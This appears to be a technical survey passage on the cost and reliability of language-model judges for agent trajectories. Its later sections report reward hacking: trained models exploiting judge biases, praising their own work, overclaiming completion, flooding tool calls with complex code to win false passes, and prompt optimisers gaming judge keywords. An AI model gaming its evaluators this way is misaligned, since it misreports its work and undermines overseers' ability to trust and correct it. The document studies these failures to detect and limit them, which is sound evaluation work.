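These tests should run again whenever the model, prompt or tools change, and the agents shouldn't have access to them. Even if none of the 30 notes in a small set changes the judge's verdict, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

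## Choosing a design within a budget

Rubric items, repeated votes, panels and tools all add model calls, and few developers can afford to use all of them on every run. Developers can easily estimate the cost in advance, but the gain is harder to predict because most studies test one design at a time and on different tasks.

### What a judge costs

For N trajectories, the cost is

cost = N × (R / b) × v × m × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out) + N × e

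Here R is the number of rubric items per trajectory, b the number of items per call, v the number of votes and m the number of judge models. The model reads t_in tokens and writes t_out tokens per call, at prices p_in and p_out. The last term, e, is the cost of environment time per run, which is zero for a judge without tools. If the models have different prices, the developer adds up the cost of each one.

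The formula closely matches a published estimate. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) estimates a cost of roughly $2,750 for one GPT-4o call on each of 38,382 coding trajectories, with 28,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per call. At $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the formula gives $2,763. Input makes up 97% of this cost, so shorter explanations would save very little.

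A tool-using judge takes several turns, and the model processes the whole history again on each one. If the first prompt has s tokens and each turn adds g, the model processes T × s + g × T(T − 1)/2 input tokens over T turns, so doubling the number of turns more than doubles the input.

Prompt caching makes repeated reading much cheaper. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later call begins the same way. If q calls share a log of L tokens, the log costs

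L × p_in × (w + (q − 1) × r)

instead of L × p_in × q, where w is the surcharge for storing it and r is the discounted rate for reading it again. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives w = 1.25 and r = 0.05 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so seven calls pay for 1.55 logs instead of seven. To get this discount, the developer has to put the log before the rubric item in the prompt and let the first call store it before sending the others. The cheaper kind of cache lasts five minutes. Different models can't share a cache.

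### Pricing 1,000 coding trajectories

Suppose a developer has 1,000 coding trajectories of 50,000 tokens each, with seven rubric items per trajectory. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and writes 500 tokens per call. The panel adds GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI lists at the same prices but with a cache-reading rate of 0.1, and a third model assumed to cost the same as GPT-6 Sol.

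The tool-using judge grades all seven items in one session of 20 turns. It starts with a 5,000-token prompt, and each turn adds 2,500 tokens, of which the judge writes 500. It also uses a container for ten minutes at $0.05 an hour.

| Design | Calls or turns per run | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single holistic call | 1 | $105 | $105 |
| One call per item | 7 | $735 | $190 |
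| Three votes per item | 21 | $2,205 | $330 |
| Panel of three models, one vote each per item | 21 | $2,205 | $630 |
| Tool-using judge | 20 | $1,258 | $292 |

With caching, three votes from one model cost about half as much as a panel of three models, because the votes all reuse one stored log. Without caching, the two designs cost the same. Using Claude Opus 5.5 as the third panel member would raise the panel's price to $790.

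Reasoning can raise these figures a lot. If the judge wrote 5,000 tokens per call, then with caching, one call per item would cost $505 instead of $190. Anthropic halves its token prices for calls that can wait, and this discount combines with caching. The discount is of little use to a tool-using judge, which needs the result of each turn before it can start the next.

The tool-using judge's cost is the least certain. A judge that decides seven items in one session may be less accurate, as judges were when Peng and colleagues put several items in one prompt. Giving each item its own eight-turn session would cost about $735 before environment time. The environment can also cost more than the $8 assumed here. OpenAI charges $0.12 for 20 minutes of a 4 GB container, or $120 for 1,000 runs, and restoring a full desktop application could cost even more.

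The choice of model affects the cost more than most of these decisions do. With Claude Haiku 5.5, one call per item would cost about $11.

### What the extra money buys

The table below estimates the cost per error removed from the 7,000 item verdicts, using the prices with caching. It counts each percentage point of improvement as 70 fewer errors, which is rough because most of the studies report balanced accuracy. The first row compares one call per item with a single call that returns all seven verdicts, which costs about the same as a call that returns one overall verdict.

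| Change | Extra cost | Best available evidence | Cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items in one call → one call per item | $85 | Often more than 10 points on coding trajectories, with four or five items per call (Peng and colleagues) | $0.12 at 10 points |
| One vote → three votes | $140 | 0.4 to 3.3 points on coding trajectories (Peng and colleagues) | $0.61 to $5 |
| One model → panel of three | $440 | Different task: 0.06 points above the best member when checking solutions to set problems (Laddha and colleagues) | $105 |
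| Reading the log → using tools | $102 | Different task: 10 to 12 points on search, data and office work (*AJ-Bench*) | $0.12 to $0.15 |

Splitting probably gives a smaller gain when a developer only wants an overall verdict. Kwok and colleagues measured a gain of 1.9 to 3.1 points on command-line tasks.

The panel may do better on coding trajectories than its row in the table indicates. The low overlap that Peng and colleagues found between judges' errors is consistent with a gain of about four points, or $1.60 per error, but nobody has measured that gain. Panels also seem to repeat the errors that are hardest to notice. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 cases in which a decision model was confident and wrong about a short text. In at least 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

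The tool row is the most likely to mislead. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) had people record pairs of similar computer tasks, then swapped the instructions to produce failures that look like finished work. In one recording, the instruction asks for a triangle in a logo but the person draws a pentagon. The study tested eight models both with tools and by direct prompting. On the 528 hardest cases, tools raised balanced accuracy for four models and lowered it for the other four. GPT-5.5 rose from 68.6% to 80.9%, while Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 77.6% to 70.4%.

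These tools only let the judge look through the recording's screenshots and actions, which the direct judges also received. In *AJ-Bench*, the tools gave access to new evidence, such as the finished files. This probably explains some of the difference, although Lù and colleagues changed the whole surrounding program along with the tools. Paying for tools makes most sense when they provide evidence that the log doesn't contain. Otherwise, the developer should first test whether the tools help the particular judge model.

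### Comparisons at equal cost

No published study seems to compare rubric items, votes, panels and tools on the same agent trajectories at equal cost. Lù and colleagues compared judging with and without tools on the same trajectories, but didn't match the cost. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports cost relative to an unverified agent, but its verifier helps a coding agent choose actions rather than grade finished work.

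Kwok and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of repetition and criteria, since they varied both on the same 200 trajectories, separately and together. Sixteen repetitions improved accuracy about as much as splitting one criterion into three, so splitting looks like a much better use of a limited budget. They also found that a single call that averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, was as accurate as an ordinary judge that repeated the evaluation 16 times. This method is worth trying first if the model provides those probabilities.

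Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, did compare costs directly, but on short chat responses. The judge scored four responses from 1 to 10 and had to give the best one the highest score. Some of the results were:

| Judge | Relative cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one vote | 1.0 | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4, one vote, with a one-sentence criterion | 1.1 | 74.7% |
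| GPT-5.4, eight votes | 5.0 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4, eight votes, with the criterion | 5.3 | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight votes, with the criterion | 1.2 | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight votes, with the criterion | 1.3 | 85.8% |

Small models with eight votes were the best value here. They also beat a low-budget version of escalation, which reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost.

Voting would probably help less on rubric items. This test counted ties as errors, and eight votes reduced GPT-5.4's tie rate from 20.4% to 4.5%, but yes-or-no verdicts don't produce such ties. The texts were also short, averaging about 576 tokens, and Peng and colleagues found that small models fell much further behind on long coding trajectories. The one-sentence criterion is still cheap to test.

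### When money is not the limit

Human labels can cost more than the judge. Labelling RuVerBench took about 12 minutes per item in total. At that pace and an assumed $50 an hour, 200 labelled items would cost about $2,000, over three times as much as the panel.

Small gains also take many labelled items to confirm. Suppose a new design corrects 12% of verdicts and turns 2% from right to wrong, for a net gain of ten percentage points. About 100 labelled items would give an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the 5% significance level. If the design corrects 4% and turns 1% wrong, for a net gain of three points, the developer needs about 430 items for the same chance of detection. Both figures assume independent items.

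The order in which to try the designs depends on what is scarce:

| Scarce resource | Suggested order |
|---|---|
| Model spending | One call per item, tools, votes, panel |
| Human labels | Tools, one call per item, votes, panel |
| Engineering time | Votes, panel, one call per item, tools |
| Time to a verdict | One call per item, votes, panel, tools |

When labels are scarce, a tool-using judge is the first choice because it can return a file path and a measured value, which a person can check quickly. A panel is the last choice because choosing its members requires labels. When engineering time is scarce, voting is the first choice because it only requires repeating a judge call. If the rubric already exists, making one call per rubric item is a better choice than voting.

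Calls for separate items, votes and models can run in parallel, but a tool-using judge's turns must run in sequence. *MCAIR* (2026) measured judge calls at about one to three seconds with inputs of up to roughly 5,500 tokens. At three seconds a turn, 20 turns would take a minute, not counting tool time. On DevAI, the tool-using judge took over ten times as long as the single-call judge.

### Starting from the errors in a labelled sample

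The average gains above may not apply to a particular judge, so a developer should first find out what kind of errors it makes. A sensible starting point is to run one call per item on a labelled sample and go through each wrong verdict with these questions:

1. Could a program settle this item? Mohammadi's rule-based checker caught every invented argument in a tool call but none of the calls to the wrong tool. A developer with the first problem hardly needs a model, while one with the second does.
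2. Was the deciding evidence in the text the judge read? If not, have a program add it to the prompt, or give the judge tools to fetch it.
3. Did the judge know what a correct result looks like? If not, provide a reference. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents that judged data-conversion code without a reference had a correlation of only about 0.25 with a human's ratings, compared with 0.61 between two humans.
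4. Do people also disagree about the item? If so, rewrite it.
5. Does the verdict change when the same call is repeated? If so, try a lower temperature or three votes.
6. Does another model usually get these cases right? If so, replace the judge or add that model to a panel.

The developer can then fix the largest group of errors that matters for the intended use, and test the change on labelled runs that weren't used to choose it.

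When comparing two agent versions, judge errors matter most if they are more common on one version than on the other. If the error rates are similar, a cheap judge is usually good enough, and the developer can spend the savings on more runs. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 5.3 points among four judges' scores for the same run and 8.7 points among repeated runs of the same agent on the same task. If the two sources of variation are independent, a single score has a standard deviation of about 10.2. Averaging three judges' scores for one run lowers this to 9.2, while averaging three runs with one judge each lowers it to 5.9. The extra runs also need agent time, so the two options don't cost the same.

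How well a judge screens deployed runs for rare harm depends on how much of that harm it misses, which overall accuracy barely reflects. On web-agent runs, Subramanian found that language-model judges detected needless repetition well, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%, but scored only 27% to 34% on unintended side effects. Only 19 runs had side effects, but Lù and colleagues also found that judges were worst at identifying this kind of failure. In one of their cases, Claude Opus 4.7 passed a recorded run in which the agent completed the requested work but posted the update to a company-wide channel. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies agents that handle transactions, points out that agreement with human preferences doesn't show what a judge misses.

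The labelled sample should include planted or specially collected harmful runs. Programs should check for any forbidden action that can be listed in advance. A cheap judge can then screen every run for harm with one question and pass suspicious ones to a tool-using judge. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are harmful, and the cheap judge flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest, or 107 runs in total. With Haiku 5.5 as the cheap judge, both stages together would cost about $36, but two harmful runs would get through however good the second judge was. If the first stage misses too many harmful runs in the sample, the developer should lower that stage's threshold before paying for a better second stage.

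False passes usually matter most for a training reward, and two judges with similar balanced accuracy can differ greatly in how many they give. On Lù and colleagues' hard cases, GPT-5.5 with tools accepted 71.8% of the correct recordings and rejected 90.0% of the incorrect ones. Qwen 3.6 27B without tools accepted 93.8% and rejected 61.5%. Their balanced accuracies were 3.3 points apart, but if 30% of an agent's runs succeeded, 75% of the runs that GPT-5.5 accepted would be real successes, compared with 51% for Qwen.

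A program that checks the result is better still where one exists. In *scBench-Long* (2026), a set of long biology tasks, only 47 of the 106 runs in the top tenth by rubric score passed the program's check. The number of runs also matters more in training. Grading 100,000 runs with one call per item would cost $19,000 with Sonnet 5.5 and about $1,100 with Haiku 5.5, so it is worth paying for a few hundred labels to find out whether Haiku 5.5 rejects bad runs as reliably as Sonnet 5.5.

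## Training or selecting agents on the judge's score

A judge's error rates apply to the kind of runs that people labelled to test it. If a developer uses the judge's scores to pick the best of many runs or to train the agent, the resulting runs will differ from that sample. Anything that raises the score becomes more common, including whatever misleads the judge. When the score rises this way but the work doesn't improve, researchers call it reward hacking.

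### How selection concentrates a judge's errors

Suppose an agent attempts task 51 many times. 20% of its runs succeed, and the judge gives them 8 out of 10. Another 78% fail and get 4. The remaining 2% also fail, but their reports are so convincing that the judge gives them 9. With a pass mark of 7, the judge is right about 98% of runs. The developer keeps only the highest-scoring run:

| Runs to choose from | Chosen run succeeds | Chosen run is a false pass | False passes as a share of accepted runs |
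|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| 5 | 62% | 10% | 14% |
| 10 | 73% | 18% | 20% |
| 50 | 36% | 64% | 64% |

The judge's average accuracy is 98% in every row. Extra runs help at first because they make it more likely that at least one succeeds. Beyond about 11 runs, they hurt because a single failed run that convinces the judge outranks every successful one. If the developer instead chose at random among the runs that passed, the share of false passes would stay at 9%.

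On hard tasks, most of the runs accepted by even a plain pass-or-fail judge can be false passes, because successes are rare. If only 1% of runs in the example succeeded, and the judge passed all of them but still passed 2.5% of failures, 71% of accepted runs would be false passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) adds that the more attempts a model needs to get an answer accepted, the more likely that answer is to be wrong.

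Selection can still be worthwhile with a good judge. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a small model trained to judge trajectories chose among several attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task and reached 90.2% success. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same attempts, reached 84.3%. Extra runs help less when the judge is weaker. On 14 tasks in *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), majority voting and a plain agent judge did best with five runs to choose from and worse with ten, though with so few tasks the decline could be noise. *Time to REFLECT* also found that judges were less accurate when picking one sound trajectory from a group than when comparing two.

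A panel reduces the problem only as far as its members' errors differ. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) show that when a developer picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, ignoring any constant bias, where v measures the spread of the panel's average error. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises this limit by 41%. If judges' scores had the error correlation that Kohli measured for verdicts (0.391), the limit for three judges would be 23% below that for one judge, and a panel of any size would lower it by at most 37%.

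### What models learn to exploit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same prompt several times, a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The most detailed experiments with rubric rewards use written answers, so they are indirect evidence about agents.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers but did not influence training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the rubric items that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

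| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training | 76–83% | 92% |
| New credit rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credit rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the progress the weak judge recorded was false. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one training run, but larger models showed the same pattern with the weak judge.

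In these errors, the judge gave too much credit, as judges also do with long trajectories. In 36% of 53,447 cases, it passed an item that the answer only partly satisfied. In another 35%, it credited something the answer never stated, and in the rest it accepted a related topic or idea in place of the required one. These proportions barely changed during training, so the model mostly led the judge to make more of the same kinds of errors.

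Easy rubric items caused a separate problem that a better judge didn't solve. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

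Models can also learn to praise their own work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, changed a judge's score to include a bonus for one known bias at a time. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. When the bonus was for self-praise, the model took more than 450 steps to learn to exploit it and ended with 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus. Models picked up shortcuts sooner when these tended to appear in good answers from the start.

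For agents, the corresponding shortcut is to claim that the work is finished. Advani found that judges tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests that current agents may overclaim because training rewarded the appearance of completion, but it doesn't test this.

A few reports come directly from agent training. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the judge and produced false passes. Adding a style check stopped this. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent could rerun the same test command to satisfy an item about repeated attempts at a fix. To prevent this, it uses programmed checks that can only subtract reward, so the agent gains nothing by triggering them. On task 51, an agent could similarly satisfy item E by opening every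 image without looking for the hidden text.

Prompt optimisation can exploit a judge's biases without changing the model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic prompt optimiser found keywords that the judge favoured and rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with them.

### Why the more accurate judge can be easier to exploit

A model can exploit a flaw in the judge only if it sometimes produces answers that trigger it. So *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines a pattern's exposure as how often the model produces it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. A pattern that appears in 2% of answers and passes 30% of the time earns more reward than one that appears in 0.1% and passes 90% of the time.

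The researchers tested this with a small model on mathematics problems. The patterns were worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never produced these naturally, so they first trained it to do so at chosen rates. The model then learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of 36 training runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-pass rate in only 6.

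A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it resists exploitation, as two of the judges show. The judge that scored 97.9% on ordinary answers accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, while the one that scored 93.3% accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one.

No exploitation occurred on easy problems. The training method compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so a worthless answer that is the only one of eight to pass is reinforced about 4.6 times as strongly as it would be if six of the eight passed. Before training, a developer can estimate the risk of exploitation by sampling the agent's runs on hard tasks and having people check the ones the judge passes.

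### Stronger judges, panels, items and tools

A stronger judge clearly helped in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments but didn't close the gaps in the rubric. The evidence for panels is less encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school mathematics, using its own estimate that its answer was correct as the reward. Accuracy rose above 90% and later collapsed while the reward kept rising. Averaging the scores of four small models, including the one in training, made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Giving the judge the true answer on 1% of prompts largely prevented it. This suggests that a few tasks with a reliable check may help more than extra judges, although agent tasks rarely have such simple answers.

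Adding rubric items seems unlikely to help if they reward the same behaviour. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead removed a random 30% or 50% of the items at each training step, and scored every answer to a prompt on the same remaining items. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps.

With the full rubric, Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. With half the items left out, it fell 16.4 points, to about 53%. The peaks were similar, so leaving items out slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Dropping similar items together worked better, because a near-copy of a missing item can keep rewarding the same shortcut. Giving more weight to the items that best separated the answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.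 Each condition had one run.

Giving a judge tools should block shortcuts that depend on false claims, but it is still unclear whether this delays reward hacking over long training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) reports that a judge that checks an application's live state made rewards more precise and agents more successful. It also reports that accepting a run only if repeated judgements are unanimous reduced false passes. The survey still describes keeping judges reliable under sustained optimisation as an open problem.

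### ARCO: a rubric that changes with the agent

A fixed rubric can become outdated as an agent improves. Once an agent has learned to search, for example, an item that asks whether it searched no longer helps. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, train a rubric model alongside the agent, which answers questions by searching a set of passages. It works like this:

1. For each action, the rubric model reads the question, the earlier steps and the action, then writes three criteria. For an early search, these might ask whether the agent is looking up the right person.
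2. The model scores the action on each criterion from −1 to 1. The average is the step's score, s_t.
3. At the end, a program compares the answer with the correct one and sets the final reward R to 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.
4. Training adjusts the rubric model to reduce (Σ s_t − R)², so that the step scores add up to the final reward. A separate penalty keeps the wording of its criteria close to that of its initial version.
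5. The agent's training credits each action with its own score and the scores of all later steps, compared with the average for actions at the same stage.

In a successful run with two searches and an answer, the scores might be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The rule fixes only their total, so it can't guarantee that the right step gets the credit.

ARCO had the highest exact-match score in all six combinations of three datasets and two base models, beating the best alternative by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Each dataset has 500 test questions, so those leads are only 4 to 14 questions, and the consistency across combinations is more convincing than any single result. Replacing the changing criteria with three fixed ones lowered one model's score from 42.8% to 38.0% on one dataset and from 65.2% to 63.8% on another. ARCO also needs more compute, because it trains a second model and runs it at every step.

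The drawback of a changing rubric is that its scores have no fixed meaning. If an agent's average step score rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the agent may have improved or the rubric model may have started scoring more leniently. These scores also can't be used to compare agents trained with different versions of the rubric model. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the exact-match check provides a fixed standard. If a language-model judge supplied R instead, the rubric model would learn step scores that reproduce that judge's errors. A changing rubric is therefore reasonable as a training signal, but the developer should evaluate every version of the agent with a frozen rubric or a test that training never uses.

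### Keeping the judge reliable over time

**A developer should check the training judge against a held-out judge of a different design.** If the training judge reads logs, the held-out judge could be a different model that opens the files. It should grade a fixed set of tasks at regular intervals, and its scores should never enter the reward. If its score falls while the training judge's score rises, the developer should pause training and inspect the runs. In Yang and colleagues' study, the held-out judge cost at least 20 times as much per token, so it graded only periodic samples. If the developer also uses its scores to choose the final version, that choice selects for the judge's errors too, so the last evaluation needs separate tasks.

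Training logs can also help detect exploitation of the judge. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers without seeing the unbiased scores. It located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average, but all six test runs contained an exploit, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

**High-scoring runs need fresh human labels.** People should keep checking a random sample of the latest top-scoring runs, in case the agent has learned a trick that fools both judges. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) calculates that it takes about 59 different failed tasks, with no false passes among them, to show that the false-pass rate is at most 5%. Several runs of one task don't count separately, because judges tend to repeat their mistakes on the same task.

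**Teams should pin the judge's version and re-test every change.** The version includes the model, prompt, rubric, tools and the software that runs the model. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* recommends labelling a balanced set of trajectories once and re-scoring it each time. This detects changes in the judge. Teams can use fresh labels to detect changes in the agent. The re-scored set shouldn't be the one used to tune the prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. If the judge changes during training, the new version should also grade earlier versions of the agent, so that a jump in the score caused by the new judge isn't mistaken for progress.

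**Decide in advance when to retire a rubric item.** There seems to be no tested rule for this, but a workable one is to have people check 30 recent passes for each item, all from different tasks:

- If six or more are false, stop rewarding the item until someone has reworded it or given the judge better evidence. The requirement itself stays in force.
- If nearly every run passes and people confirm the passes, remove the item from the reward, since it no longer separates good runs from bad ones. Keep it in the evaluation in case the agent stops meeting it.
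- If the item guards against serious harm, keep it as a gate even if every run passes. A single confirmed false pass is enough reason to repair it.
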